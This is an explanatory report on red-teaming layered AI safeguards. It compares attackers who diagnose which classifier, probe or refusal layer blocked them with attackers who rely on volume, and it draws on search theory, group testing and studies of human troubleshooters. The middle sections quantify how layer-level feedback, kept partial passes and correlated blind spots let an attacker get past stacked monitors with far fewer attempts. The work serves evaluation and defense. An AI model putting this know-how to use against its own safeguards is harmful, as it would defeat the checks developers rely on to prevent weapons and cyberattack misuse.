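# Diagnosis and brute force in red-teaming layered AI defenses

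## Layered safeguards and two ways of testing them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers no longer rely on a single safeguard to prevent misuse. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, run separate programs that check its inputs and outputs, and review suspicious accounts afterwards. They also ask people to attack the combined defenses, a practice called red-teaming. An attack that gets a harmful answer out of a protected model is called a jailbreak.

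Some red-teamers attack layered defenses by trying one known technique after another until something gets through or time runs out. Others stop after a failure, guess which barrier caught them, and design the next attempt to check the guess. If the second approach finds holes that the first misses, a system tested only with the first may be weaker than its test results suggest.

### One request through a stack

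Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about its Claude Fable 5 model, gives the usual rationale for combining safeguards, called "defense in depth". No single mechanism is a perfect defense, but together they make the model very hard to misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists a similar set of safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection of abuse. Each protective component, inside the model or around it, is a safeguard layer. Several layers used together form a safeguard stack, and a harmful request succeeds only if every layer lets it through.

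Suppose someone asks an AI system for a nerve agent recipe. Such a system typically has four layers of safeguards, though their number and order vary.

The request first reaches an input classifier. This is a type of guard classifier, a separate model used only to judge whether a prompt or response breaks a policy. It receives only the prompt, since no response exists yet. It scores how likely the prompt is to be harmful, and a threshold on that score determines whether the prompt is allowed or blocked.

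If the prompt passes, the protected model receives it. The safeguard at this stage is the model's refusal training, which produces no separate verdict. The model may refuse, start to help, or do something in between, such as answering in generalities.

As the model processes and generates text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability, p = σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant and σ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probe flags the text when p exceeds a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with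 cyberattacks. Because the model computes its activations anyway, running a probe adds almost no cost. The best probes performed about as well as a full language model acting as judge and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much.

The output classifier comes last and checks the reply, often piece by piece as the model produces it. Some harmful replies look harmless without the prompt, so a classifier that receives only the reply can miss them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, therefore introduced an "exchange classifier" that checks the reply together with the prompt.

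Some layers trigger a further check instead of blocking content themselves. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe screens all traffic and sends only the suspicious part to a check that takes more compute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes probes that can pause a reply partway through while another check determines whether the content is harmful. If it is not, the reply resumes. In the same system, a fast classifier sends conversations on sensitive topics to a slower "safety reasoner", which decides whether to block them.

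Such arrangements save money, but they let one layer's mistake switch off another. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes an early version of its defense that used a gate to decide which requests needed protection. Of 300 harmful test requests, the gate cleared 116 as safe and passed them to the model with no defense.

Two layers can also fail on the same harmful input without being connected in this way. This is called co-failure, and OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make it less common.

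Every threshold risks false refusals, in which a safeguard keeps a harmless request from being answered. Kramár and colleagues, setting thresholds for their probes, counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. Anthropic accepted more false refusals with Fable 5, deliberately blocking a "safety margin" of requests that were probably fine. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking the model "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later announced an update that cut such biology-related switches by about 85 percent.

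Users learn different amounts from a block, depending on the system. On Fable models, most blocked requests go visibly to a less capable model, though Anthropic gives some no fallback. *SoK*, a survey of such defenses by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), describes a generic design in which a block replaces the reply with a stock apology. This can look much like a refusal from the model itself, so the user may learn only that the request failed.

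### What red-teamers do and what they count

A 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming as organized testing that looks for "flaws and vulnerabilities", often in a controlled setting and with the system's developers. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) quote that definition and classify red-teaming by method (people writing prompts, software generating them, or a mixture) and by whether a company's own staff or outsiders do it. Red-teaming also includes open-ended searches for new risks, but the focus here is on attempts to break safeguards.

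Many groups now help test a major release. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours in total testing it. OpenAI had four private organizations attack Astra's safeguards, and one measured portion of its automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computation of the model under attack.

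Red-teamers usually summarize their results with the attack success rate, which is the share of either harmful requests or individual attempts that get a harmful answer. The two rates can differ widely. If an attacker tries each of 100 harmful requests 50 times, and exactly one try per request works, the rate is 2 percent by attempts and 100 percent by requests. OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers, which adjust over several turns of conversation, uses the stricter standard. The attacker gets a budget of n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

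Results also depend on which part of the system the testers attacked. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the guard allows the exchange and the answer is harmful, and they keep a separate "pass guardrail rate" for attempts that get past the guard alone. If a guard on the input lets through 30 of 100 harmful prompts and the model refuses 25 of those, the pass rate is 30 percent and the attack success rate is 5 percent. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* accepts red-teaming of either the combined safeguards or single components as evidence, but the two kinds of result are not interchangeable. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a fixed set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts, against 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That test ran on the model without the production classifiers, so it measures only one layer.

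A plain success rate also gives a trivial slip the same weight as a disaster. Developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single approach that defeats a system's safeguards across many harmful requests. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale that scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. Cunningham and colleagues tested for breadth directly by requiring red-teamers to find one strategy that drew detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Testers found 13 of these vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against an older stack and 2 in 226,000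 against one with an exchange classifier. At the older rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four. The improvement may well be real, but the comparison is based on very few vulnerabilities.

### The dead lamp

A lamp that will not light illustrates the difference between the testing styles. The cause may be the bulb, the fuse in the plug or the wall socket.

Brute force means making many independent or nearly independent attempts and relying on volume, like flipping a dead lamp's switch fifty times. Repeated flipping works on the lamp only if a contact is loose. Brute force makes more sense against a language model, because the model's output varies from run to run and a request that failed ninety-nine times may succeed on the hundredth.

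Technique-cycling means trying known techniques in turn without using the failures to explain what blocked them, so each failure only rules out one technique. Someone who takes this approach to a broken lamp replaces the bulb, then the fuse, then tries the lamp in another room, because that is the usual order.

A third person plugs a radio into the same socket. The radio can't light the lamp, but if it plays, the socket is fine, and if it stays silent, there is no point in buying bulbs. This is diagnosis, which means forming a hypothesis about why an attempt failed and choosing the next attempt to test it. Localization is the part of diagnosis that identifies which component is at fault, or which layer stopped an attempt. It can fall well short of a full explanation. Someone can discover that a fuse has blown without learning why, and the next fuse may blow too.

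Now suppose the bulb and the fuse are both dead. Our technique-cycler swaps the bulb, sees no light, puts the old bulb back, swaps the fuse, sees no light again, and concludes that neither was the problem. A tester can make the same mistake with a stack of safeguards. When a request would trip two layers, an attempt that gets past only one looks the same as an attempt that gets past neither. Layer-level feedback, which identifies the layer that blocked an attempt, removes the confusion. Ordinary users rarely get it, but OpenAI gave the private firms testing Astra feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the stack.

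These styles overlap. Most people who change the bulb first do so because bulbs fail most often, which is already a rough hypothesis. A red-teamer may run through twenty known techniques, notice a pattern in the failures and only then begin to diagnose, using those results as data. A program can also adapt to a defense without containing any account of what the defense is, by repeatedly varying the prompts that scored best. Adaptation alone is therefore poor evidence of diagnosis. A better sign is that the tester picked the next attempt because its result would tell two explanations apart.

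### Three separate claims

Discussions of red-teaming tend to conflate three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that skilled testers diagnose more than unskilled ones, that they succeed because they diagnose, and that evaluations without diagnosing attackers overstate how safe a system is.

The claim about skill is the easiest to check, since it only requires watching people work, but it also proves the least. Skilled testers know more techniques, write better prompts and probably persist longer, and any of these could explain their results even if their theorizing didn't help.

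Showing that diagnosis causes success would require comparing the same attackers, on the same budget, with and without diagnosis. It would also require an equal-budget baseline, which is the success expected from repeating independent attempts on that budget. Without this baseline, success that came from making many attempts may be credited to diagnosis. Ordinary practice is far from such a test. OpenAI, for example, gave outside testers layer-level feedback and reports that it let them probe likely weak points "far more systematically". They found no jailbreak that met the company's severity criteria. Because no matching group worked without the feedback, we can't tell whether it helped, or how much.

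Kramár and colleagues came closer while building a set of disguised attack prompts to test their probes. They first built an attacker that revised each prompt based on whether it had succeeded, but dropped it because it was not significantly better than a single rewrite with no feedback. This is evidence against the idea that iteration always helps. It is less informative about diagnosis, because the attacker received no information about why a prompt had failed.

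The claim about evaluations is more about the tests than the testers, and it depends on who will actually attack the system. It could be false even if diagnosis works very well, because a developer's automated search might be large enough to find the same holes. Evaluations might also overstate safety for other reasons, such as using a fixed list of old prompts. One episode in Cunningham and colleagues' paper illustrates the worry but is hard to interpret. Participants in a paid bounty program sent 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of the stack, and no single jailbreak they found drew out answers to all the target questions in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Expert red-teamers outside the program then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, so the bounty result did overstate its robustness. But the experts had automated tools and put in substantial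 effort, in addition to their expertise, so the episode doesn't show how much diagnosis contributed.

Very little research tests the causal claim directly, so the evidence has to come from several kinds of study, each incomplete. Search theory can put a value on knowing which layer is faulty, but it doesn't study people. Experiments on human troubleshooters do, but mostly with people repairing circuits and engines. Other evidence comes from interviews with people who attack systems and records of what they tried. Finally, trials of automated attackers let a researcher remove one component and repeat the trial.

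## What theory says about the value of knowing which layer failed

The simplest way to measure the value of localization is to compare how many attempts a tester needs on average with and without knowing which layer did the blocking. The comparison assumes that each attempt gets past layer i with probability pᵢ, regardless of earlier attempts and what the other layers do.

### Multiplying and adding

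With one layer, the tester needs E attempts on average to get through. The first attempt fails with probability 1 − p, which puts the tester back at the start, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. If the layer lets through one attempt in 20, the tester needs 20 attempts on average.

With k layers, a tester who learns only whether a harmful answer came back has to get past every layer in a single attempt. The chance of that is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, so the tester needs 1/(p₁p₂…pₖ) attempts on average. A tester who can tell that an attempt got past layer 1, and can keep whatever worked while working on layer 2, can get past the layers one at a time, which takes 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₖ attempts on average.

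| Layers, each letting through 5% of attempts | Average attempts, blind search | Average attempts, one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 | 40 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 60 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 80 |

The gap is just as wide on a fixed budget. Given 60 attempts against three layers, the layer-by-layer tester succeeds about 58 percent of the time, while a tester who makes 60 independent attempts on the whole stack succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. The figure of 60 is slightly pessimistic for the layer-by-layer tester, who could work on all three layers at once and would need only about 36 attempts if every layer returned its own verdict each time.

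The savings are large only if each layer is strong. If each of the three let through half of all attempts, blind search would take 8 attempts and the layer-by-layer method 6, so finding out which layer failed would hardly be worth the effort.

This argument dates from the 1950s and the early study of control and feedback in machines. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, compared searching for a whole solution with what he called selection by components. If a problem has n components with k possible values each, there are kⁿ combinations to search, but only k × n values if the searcher can settle each component separately. With a thousand components, a hundred values each and one test per second, searching component by component takes a little over a day, while searching whole combinations would take far longer than the age of the universe.

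Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes a safe with ten dials, each numbered from 0 to 99. A thief working blindly would try about fifty billion billion settings on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500. The clicks account for the whole reduction, so the thief needs no extra skill.

A real lock with this defect came to light in 2011. Wi-Fi Protected Setup is a feature of home routers that lets someone configure the network with an eight-digit PIN. The official advisory, CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), explains that the router's response to a wrong PIN revealed whether the first half was correct. The last digit is a checksum, which anyone can calculate from the other seven, so there were really 10⁷, or ten million, PINs to try. Checking the halves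 separately cut that to 10⁴ + 10³, or 11,000. (The advisory gives the starting figure as 10⁸, which ignores the checksum.)

Many routers also had no limit on wrong guesses. Routers from one vendor, Technicolor, locked for five minutes after five tries, but they still revealed when the first half of a PIN was correct. The company found that, with this leak, an attacker could try every possibility in about 189 hours, or eight days. Without it, the lockout would have been a good defense, since trying ten million PINs at the same pace would have taken nearly 20 years.

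### How much a verdict can reveal

Information theory gives a way to measure the value of knowing which layer failed. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A test with m possible outcomes, with probabilities q₁ to qₘ, yields on average H = −Σ qⱼ log₂ qⱼ bits. H reaches its maximum, log₂ m, when all the outcomes are equally likely. So a verdict of "blocked" or "answered" carries at most 1 bit, and a verdict with four possible outcomes carries at most 2.

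Most verdicts carry far less information than the maximum. In the three-layer example, a blind attempt succeeds once in 8,000 tries, so the tester is almost certain of the result beforehand and each verdict provides only about 0.0018 bits. If the system also names the first layer that blocked the attempt, the figure rises to about 0.30 bits, roughly 170 times as much. That is still well below the 2-bit maximum because most attempts stop at the first layer.

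A blocked request resembles a positive result in group testing. The method began in the 1940s, when the economist Robert Dorfman proposed saving on syphilis tests for US Army conscripts by mixing blood from many of them and testing the mixture. A negative result cleared everyone in the pool, while a positive one meant that at least one person was infected, without showing who. Similarly, a block that doesn't identify the layer responsible shows only that at least one layer stopped the request. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) surveys the mathematics.

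Aldridge and colleagues give a lower limit on the number of tests, which they call the counting bound. T yes/no tests can produce at most 2ᵀ different patterns of results, and each possible explanation must have its own pattern. If one or more of three layers might be blocking a request, there are seven possible explanations, so identifying the right one with certainty takes at least three yes/no tests. Tests with more possible outcomes lower the limit, which is the formal argument for layer-level feedback. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) tested seven language models and found that the number of queries an attack needed was inversely proportional to the information in each reply, but only for attackers that adapted to the replies.

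### Which test to run first

A yes/no test gives the most information when both answers are equally likely. A tester should therefore pick the test that comes closest to dividing the remaining probability in half, which is called the half-split rule. Each ideal test halves the list of suspects, so finding the failed one among N equally likely suspects takes about log₂ N tests.

A US Army maintenance manual, reproduced on Integrated Publishing's *Half-Split Method of Troubleshooting*, applies the rule to a signal that passes through eight stages and fails at one of them. The technician first measures at the midpoint. If the signal is fine there, the fault lies in the last four stages, and the technician measures next in the middle of those. Three measurements always find the faulty stage. Integrated Publishing's *Half-Split Method of Troubleshooting (cont)* says this is about half the number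 needed to trace the signal from one end, and that the savings are larger on longer circuits. By direct count, tracing takes an average of 4.4 to 5.5 measurements, depending on whether the technician also checks the two ends. With 64 stages, the half-split method takes 6 measurements, while tracing takes more than 32 on average. Miller, Folley and Smith wrote about the method in *Systematic Trouble Shooting and the Half-Split Technique* (1953), and experimenters have since tried teaching it to people.

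The rule is to halve the probability, though, which may not mean halving the list. *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013) makes this point about a simple halving method that always starts with large pools. Such pools very probably contain an infected member, so the early tests reveal little. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the first of four layers blocked a request, and a 10 percent chance for each of the others. Testing the first two layers together against the last two yields 0.72 bits of information. Testing the first layer alone yields 0.88, so starting with the most likely layer can be the better choice.

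Tests also differ in how much time and money they take. Rob Foshay, a training specialist whose account appears in Nickols (2016, *Knowledge Worker*), reports that expert troubleshooters choose the test that gives the most information for the least time or money. A quick or inexpensive test that yields half a bit can be a better choice than a slow or expensive one that yields a whole bit.

These refinements save very little for a stack of four layers. If exactly one layer is blocking and all four are equally likely, half-splitting takes 2 tests and checking the layers in order takes 2.25 on average. With several faults, halving can take more tests than checking each layer individually. *Adaptive Group Testing on Networks with Community Structure* (2021) gives a guarantee that repeated halving finds d infected members among n people in at most d⌈log₂ n⌉ + d + 1 tests, where the brackets mean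 rounding up. For two blocking layers out of four, that limit is seven tests, while checking each layer individually takes four.

Half-splitting becomes more useful once the tester knows which layer blocked the request and wants to know why, since the list of possible reasons may be long. It only works if the true reason is on the list. Foshay says that experts typically consider no more than about seven hypotheses, and that if the actual cause is not among them, there is a good chance they will never find it.

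### When the assumptions fail

The figure of 60 attempts rests on several assumptions that safes satisfy and safeguard stacks may not.

In his safe-cracking example, Simon explicitly assumed, among other things, that once a dial is set, the thief never needs to touch it again. But the same prompt to a language model affects every layer's verdict, so a revision that gets past one layer may be blocked by another that the previous version had passed.

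To extend the model, suppose each new revision preserves a pass at any given solved layer with probability r. The second layer then takes 1/(p × r) attempts, because a revision must pass it and still pass the first. The third takes 1/(p × r²). With p at 0.05, the total rises from 60 attempts when r is 1 to 140 when r is 0.5 and 2,220 when r is 0.1. If r falls to 0.05, a revision is no more likely than a fresh attempt to pass the layers already solved, and the total is 8,420, slightly worse than blind search.

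Ashby distinguished systems whose parts are completely independent from those in which one part affects another but not the reverse. One-way influence still allows some searching by parts, since the searcher can settle the unaffected part first. In a stack of defenses, however, influence runs both ways once a tester starts editing prompts. The output classifier's verdict cannot change what the input classifier did earlier, but a tester who revises the prompt to change the output also changes what the input classifier sees. Real stacks probably lie somewhere between the full independence of the clicking safe and total entanglement. Simon called systems whose parts interact only weakly "nearly decomposable", and searching these part by part should still achieve much of the reduction in trials that full independence allows.

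Wrong verdicts also reduce how much a tester learns from each test. If a yes/no verdict is wrong at random 10 percent of the time, a test yields at most 0.53 bits instead of 1, so the tester needs nearly twice as many tests. *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* uses similar limits from the theory of noisy communication channels to bound what error-prone tests can achieve. Random errors mostly just increase the number of tests needed, because a tester can run each test three times and take the majority verdict, which cuts the error rate from 10 percent to 2.8 percent.

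Consistent errors are worse, because repeating the test gives the same wrong answer. A tester who mistakes a classifier's stock apology for the model's own refusal may use the whole budget on the wrong layer. Half-splitting is especially vulnerable because one wrong answer at the start discards the half of the list that contains the true cause, and every later test searches the other half.

Early layers also hide later ones. If the input classifier blocks a request, nothing reaches the output classifier, so the tester learns nothing about that layer. This alone doesn't invalidate the arithmetic, because a tester with layer-level feedback can solve the layers in order. But an outsider, who unlike a developer can't feed text directly to the output classifier, can't start in the middle as the Army technician does. And if the first layer lets through only one attempt in a thousand, a tester with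 a budget of 500 will probably finish without any evidence about the later layers, however weak they are.

A tester who sees only "blocked" can't tell which layers an attempt got past, so there is no partial success to keep. The total goes back to 8,000 attempts unless the tester can get the missing information some other way, such as by testing each layer separately. These side tests cannot produce a harmful answer themselves, but at these odds they can save many attempts. Even with 100 of them for each layer, the total would be only 360.

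These complications make diagnosis harder or less reliable, but correlation between layers reduces the number of attempts blind search needs. So far each layer has passed or blocked attempts independently of the others. If the layers are perfectly correlated, any input that passes one passes them all, so three layers with a pass rate of 0.05 each act as a single layer. Blind search and layer-by-layer testing then both need 20 attempts, and diagnosis has no advantage.

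A small correlation between layers can remove most of a stack's resistance to blind search. Suppose three layers pass or block together on 1 percent of attempts and act independently on the rest. The average number of attempts blind search needs drops from 8,000 to about 1,600. If the layers act together on 10 percent of attempts, it drops to about 196. How often real layers fail together has to be measured, but the calculation suggests that a stack's resistance to brute force may depend more on rare shared blind spots than on the pass rates of its layers.

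It also suggests a limit to what developers gain by making their layers more independent, as OpenAI tries to do with Astra. If that succeeds completely, the number of attempts needed in this example rises from 20 to 8,000 for blind search, but only to 60 for an attacker who can tell which layer stopped an attempt and keep partial solutions.

### When diagnosis pays and when volume does

Attempts don't all cost the same. A diagnosing tester may spend half an hour thinking about a failure, while a program can send another request in seconds. Suppose each attempt by the diagnosing tester costs w times as much as a blind one, and that localization takes L extra attempts. If P is the chance that one blind attempt gets past the whole stack, and solved layers stay solved, diagnosis is cheaper when

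w × (L + 1/p₁ + … + 1/pₖ) < 1/P.

If an attempt has a 0.05 chance of getting past each of three independent layers, and localization is free, diagnosis is cheaper than brute force as long as its attempts cost less than about 133 times as much as blind ones. At hypothetical prices of $5 for a specialist's attempt and one cent for an automated one, the ratio is 500, so brute force is cheaper. With a fourth independent layer, the break-even ratio rises to 2,000 and the specialist is cheaper. If there are three layers but they act as one on 10 percent of attempts, the break-even ratio is only about 3.

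Theory therefore favors diagnosis when a stack has several strong layers that fail independently, when some signal distinguishes them, and when progress against one layer is not lost while working on the next. The case is stronger when attempts are penalized, because a lockout like Technicolor's, a ban on suspicious accounts or a charge for each query hinders a blind search far more than a short, planned one. It is also stronger when one explanation holds across many harmful requests, as a universal jailbreak would require, because the work of finding it doesn't have to be repeated for each request.

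Brute force is the better choice when attempts take few resources, when verdicts are uninformative or misleading, or when one input often passes every layer. It also does well when successes are common. In Ashby's example, a random search of a grid took about 3.6 trials to find an acceptable square. A searcher who knew how those squares clustered, and moved to a different area after two misses in a row, needed about 2.4, an improvement few people would put much effort into gaining.

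Brute force also saves time, because a program can send 8,000 independent attempts at once, while a tester who learns from each failure has to wait for it. But diagnosis does not always require waiting. Aldridge (2012), in *Adaptive Group Testing as Channel Coding with Feedback*, proved that choosing each test based on the last "does not help much" in group testing, since the same lower bound applies to tests planned in advance. A developer who knows that exactly one of four layers blocks a request can find it with two simultaneous tests, one using layers 3 and 4 and the other using layers 2 and 4, because each layer gives a different pair of results. An outsider who cannot switch layers on and off cannot run these tests, and may also face a limit on attempts that the developer does not.

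## Experiments and field studies of human troubleshooters

Half-splitting describes what an ideal troubleshooter would do. Since the 1950s, researchers have studied what technicians, mechanics and programmers do when something breaks. They have found that even skilled people often follow simpler rules than half-splitting.

### Tracing the system and matching the symptoms

For *Mental Procedures in Real-Life Tasks*, Rasmussen and Jensen (1974) recorded electronics technicians thinking aloud as they repaired instruments in their normal workplace. According to *Notes on human performance analysis* (Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen, 1981), the researchers coded each mental step in a formal language, had a computer print the sequence, and looked through the printouts for recurring routines.

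Much of the work consisted of quick checks. A technician would measure at one point, judge the reading good or bad, and move on, often without working out everything the reading implied. A careful reasoner could have found the same faults with fewer measurements, so this is wasteful by the standards of information theory, but Rasmussen and Jensen considered it sensible. A measurement takes seconds, while reasoning through an unfamiliar circuit is slow and easy to get wrong. The technicians' job was also to get the instrument working, which doesn't require a full explanation of why it failed.

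Rasmussen called this kind of work topographic search, meaning a search that traces the system itself. The technician takes a reading along a chosen path or in a chosen area and compares it with what a healthy system would give. If the signal is good at one point and bad at the next, the fault lies between them, and the technician searches that stretch more closely. Half-splitting is a topographic search with a rule for choosing where to measure next that keeps the number of readings low.

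Symptomatic search starts from the symptoms and looks for a known fault that produces them. Sometimes the troubleshooter recognizes the pattern. In one reactor-simulator session that Hollnagel and colleagues transcribed, alarms interrupted an operator who was busy with another problem, and he immediately attributed them to trouble with a condensate pump. When no pattern comes to mind, the troubleshooter can suppose a fault, work out which symptoms it would cause, and compare those with the real ones.

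Topographic search requires knowing how the system behaves when it works, so it can find a fault that nobody has seen before. Symptomatic search requires remembering known faults. It can be almost instant, but it fails when the fault isn't among those remembered, and it can mislead when a new fault looks like an old one.

Most people use both diagnosis and brute force. *Problem Solving in a Natural Task as a Function of Experience* (Lancaster and Kolodner, 1987) followed three students at a technical school for car mechanics: one in his first quarter, one starting his second year, and one near the end of his second year who also worked part-time as a mechanic. Each week an instructor planted a fault in a car, and an experimenter playing the customer described one symptom. The students could run any test except a road test.

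| Planted fault | First quarter | Start of second year | End of second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked fuel line | Said only that fuel was not arriving | Found it | Did not try |
| Dead battery cell | Found it | Blamed the starter | Found it |
| Bad connection at the fuel pump fuse | Did not try | Blamed the relay | Found it |
| Loose ground wires from the engine computer | Blamed the fuel pump | No diagnosis | Blamed an injector part |
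| Open tachometer circuit | No diagnosis | Found it | Did not try |
| Badly adjusted timing | Did not try | Found it | Found it |

Lancaster and Kolodner concluded that the students combined a set of links between symptoms and failures with a causal model of the engine. Given a car that cranks but won't start, a mechanic uses the links to choose among the fuel, air and ignition systems, then uses the model to search inside the chosen system. The most advanced student usually settled on a system before considering its parts. The beginner was as ready to suspect one small component as a whole system. He also averaged only three hypotheses per car, about half as many as the other two students.

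The solution rates (one in four, three in six, three in four) prove little, because there was only one student at each level and the students were learning as they went, since the instructor demonstrated the right procedure after each session. On the car with loose ground wires, the advanced student went through nine hypotheses, more than on any other car, but still got it wrong because the right one wasn't among them.

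### What experts do differently

The clearest numbers on expertise come from software. Vessey (1985), in *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, recorded 16 programmers at a government computer center in Brisbane as they thought aloud while looking for a bug. The program printed a sales report that was supposed to show a branch, salesperson or customer number only when it changed. Vessey removed a line that reset a marker after each change, so the program repeated the same numbers row after row. Half the programmers got a version with the missing line high in the program's logic, and the rest got one with a similar line missing lower down, where earlier research suggested it would be harder to find. Everyone received the program, input data, and the correct and faulty printouts.

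The programmers' managers had sorted them into experts and novices, mainly by years on the job, but this was a poor guide to speed. The experts took an average of 20 minutes 24 seconds and the novices 23 minutes 19 seconds. The fastest person in the study had been working as a programmer for two weeks.

Vessey then sorted the same 16 people by how smoothly they worked, based on how often they switched activities, rechecked the problem, or jumped to a different part of the material. The experts by this measure took 15 minutes 40 seconds and the novices 28 minutes 3 seconds, and all five people who proposed a wrong repair were novices. Some of this gap is circular, because a person who spends longer on a program has more time to do these things, so slow workers were likely to be classed as novices whatever the reason for their slowness.

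Experts averaged about 18 separate steps and novices about 27, but the time per step did not differ significantly, so the experts saved time by taking fewer steps. The difference in total time was much larger on the harder bug, which took experts about 17 minutes and novices 36, than on the easier one, which took experts about 15 minutes and novices 20.

One novice found the harder bug in under 14 minutes, faster than five of the other seven people who worked on it, and then spent another 25 minutes convincing himself he was right. According to Vessey, he needed the extra time because he did not yet understand how the program worked and so had nothing to check his answer against.

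Vessey's recordings also show that both expert and novice programmers stated hypotheses about the bug, but usually kept reading the program rather than using these hypotheses to decide what to do next. This raises a problem for the idea that troubleshooters succeed by testing hypotheses. Much of this successful debugging would hardly count under this report's definition of diagnosis, which requires choosing the next attempt to test an explanation. Vessey proposed, subject to further testing, that experts first build a broad picture of the whole system, while novices either plunge into details or survey the program without seeing how its parts fit together.

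Studies of other trades also suggest that understanding the system helps troubleshooters. *Learning to Troubleshoot* (Jonassen and Hung, 2006) reviews several of them. In one, novices working on a radar set concentrated on its power supply and physical layout, while experienced technicians followed the flow of information through it. In another, the more successful troubleshooters described more accurately how the parts of their system were connected. It is less clear whether experts favor one search method. In some of the work reviewed, experts narrowed the possibilities by tracing the system in an efficient order. In other work, tracing was more typical of novices, while experts reasoned about what each part was for.

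They also list strategies that people use in many kinds of system. Trial and error, in which people check parts of the system at random, is most common among novices. An exhaustive search tests every possible fault in turn and is practical only in simple systems. Technique-cycling resembles an exhaustive search, but it goes through a list of attacks, which may not include any that work.

### Whether training helps

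Training experiments are better evidence of cause than comparisons of experts with novices, because the researcher decides who learns the method.

Morris and Rouse reviewed the research in *Review and Evaluation of Empirical Research in Troubleshooting* (1985) and concluded, as Jonassen and Hung report, that teaching theoretical principles, such as the physics of circuits, is not an effective way to train troubleshooters. Later studies by Johnson and colleagues found that good and poor troubleshooters had similar theoretical knowledge of the system, and that students' theoretical knowledge did not predict how well they found faults. Jonassen and Hung still consider some theory necessary for beginners, and cite evidence that it matters when people move to a different kind of system.

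Troubleshooters can also be taught a search rule. In *Application of the Half-Split Technique to Problem-Solving Tasks*, Goldbeck, Bernstein and colleagues (1957) trained people to use half-splitting and gave them fault-finding problems of varying difficulty. The training helped with simple problems but did little by itself for complex ones, because people had trouble working out which components were still suspects. The mathematics of half-splitting assumes that the suspects are already known.

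A more ambitious course tried to teach the search rule and the list together. Schaafstal, Schraagen and van Berlo (2000), in *Cognitive Task Analysis and Innovation of Training*, used observations of working technicians to design this course in "structured troubleshooting" for the Dutch navy. They built on Schaafstal and Schraagen (1992), *A method for cognitive task analysis*, which analyzes expert work by separating the overall sequence of goals, the local procedures for reaching each goal, and the knowledge of the equipment those procedures require. Students learned a general routine for finding faults and a breakdown of their equipment into functional blocks, smaller blocks within those, and so on down to components.

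Technicians who took the new course, which was also shorter, solved twice as many malfunctions as those trained the traditional way, and solved them in less time. This is the best evidence in the troubleshooting literature that a diagnostic method can cause success, since both groups were ordinary trainees who differed in what they had learned. But the course changed several things at once. The functional breakdown of the system may have accounted for most of the improvement, with the general routine adding little, or the old course may simply have been bad. The result shows that teaching a functional breakdown and a routine for using it works better than conventional instruction, but without a third group given the same breakdown and told to guess, we can't tell whether reasoning from failures beats an equal number of low-effort guesses.

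### When experience misleads

Other research is less favorable to expert diagnosis. Besnard and Bastien-Toniazzo (1999), in *Expert Error in Trouble-Shooting*, asked experienced and novice electronics workers to find a rare fault in a circuit, and the novices did better. The experts spent their effort on the common faults that experience had taught them to expect, while the novices had fewer such expectations.

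This exploratory study used a single device and a fault unusual enough to trip up experts, so it provides little evidence of how often experience misleads people in ordinary work. In a workshop where nine faults out of ten are familiar, the person who guesses the familiar fault first will usually be faster. But the experiment does show that experience can become a disadvantage, even for people who are good at their jobs. The same thing may have happened among Lancaster and Kolodner's mechanics, where the beginner found the dead battery cell and the second-year student blamed the starter, but a difference on a single car could easily be chance.

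Rasmussen and Lind (1981), in *Coping with complexity*, observe that operators in industrial control rooms, facing thousands of instruments, learn to rely on one or a few convenient readings as signs of the plant's internal state. Skilled operators also have firm expectations and check them only when in doubt. These habits are very efficient in familiar conditions. But the convenient readings only happen to accompany the internal state, and a new fault can break the connection. The operator then makes the usual response to the reading even though the plant is in a different state.

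In a later paper, *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems* (1982), Rasmussen and Lind distinguish between acting on rules, in which a familiar sign triggers a known response, and reasoning from a mental model of how the system works. People have to fall back on reasoning, which is slower, when no rule fits, but they may not notice that a rule has stopped fitting. Rasmussen and Lind add that the underlying mental processes become visible mainly when performance breaks down. This is a good reason to take even small studies of expert error seriously.

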